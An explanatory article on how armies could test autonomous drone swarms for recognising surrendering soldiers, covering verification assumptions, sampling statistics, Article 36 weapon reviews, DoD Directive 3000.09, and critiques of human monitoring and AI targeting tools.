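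A proof depends on its assumptions, though. The engineers may have assumed that the computer handles each message within a tenth of a second, or that no other program can send commands to the motors. Testers should try to break these assumptions, for example by flooding the drone with messages. The army also has to make sure that the drone runs the program the engineers proved correct, including after an update.

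Testing should continue once the army is using the weapon, because enemies will learn new tricks and soldiers will surrender in ways that nobody staged in earlier tests. A sensible first step is to run the surrender detector on drones that people still fly by remote control, without letting it affect the attack, and compare its output with what reviewers see in the video.

The reviewers need to examine a random sample of strikes as well as the detector's alarms, to catch the surrenders it missed. By the same arithmetic as before, if they examine 300 random strikes and find no one who had surrendered, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of strikes had such a person present. But surrenders may be so rare that the reviewers would learn little from this about how the swarm treats people who surrender. Finding 300 real surrenders could take years, which is one reason to stage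 them before deployment.

The sample will also be biased, because it will include few attacks by drones that lost their links. A second drone filming from a distance could record some of those attacks. The army should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the weapon, such as two confirmed strikes on people who had clearly surrendered.

### What official reviews require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no method of testing and no acceptable failure rate, and the state does not have to publish its findings. A reviewer could use the results of a surrender test to set conditions on the drones' use. For example, if the drones recognised surrender reliably only in clear air, the reviewer could approve them for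 use against infantry only in clear air. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires training and procedures that provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions. Those conditions include an adaptive enemy "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which could reasonably cover false surrenders staged in a test.

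A weapon that cannot finish its attack within its limits must stop or consult an operator. Those limits include time, area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A commander could make surrender one of them, but this passage does not require that or give a number for "sufficient confidence".

The 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for changes to its definitions. The deadline passed in early September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check whether the Pentagon has replaced it.

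NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI. The main policy document therefore doesn't list scenarios for a tester to stage. The Pentagon may still test AI weapons, since it keeps detailed test methods in separate manuals. NOTUS also reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the update will weaken safety rules and human input.

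Other official documents describe or propose more autonomy under human supervision. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill would make it policy to use autonomy as much as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

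If armies rely on people to monitor a swarm, those people have to be part of the test. An operator might watch eight video feeds for two hours before one of them shows a squad raising its hands. The testers should measure how often he notices, how long he takes, and whether his order to stop still arrives before the last abort point.

In *Testing the Limits*, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, make a similar demand for the AI tools that help armies choose targets. They want states to test the whole arrangement, including the operators, their screens, the chain of command and the speed of the work. They argue that AI companies mostly test their models in static, controlled conditions, and that the tests that decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover compliance with the law of war.

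Shoker and Dorsey also think the American government is losing its ability to check such systems. The Pentagon says its centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. It also reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an army exercise, but Shoker and Dorsey point out that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate.

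Their article is about tools that advise people, so it is not direct evidence of how anyone tests drone swarms. The complaint applies at least as strongly to a swarm, since an operator can reject a bad suggestion but may be unable to recall a drone. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, but they do not say what failure rate would count as proof. Until states agree on a rate, an army could run 30 trials without a failure and call its swarm tested, even though the swarm might still attack almost one surrendering squad in ten.
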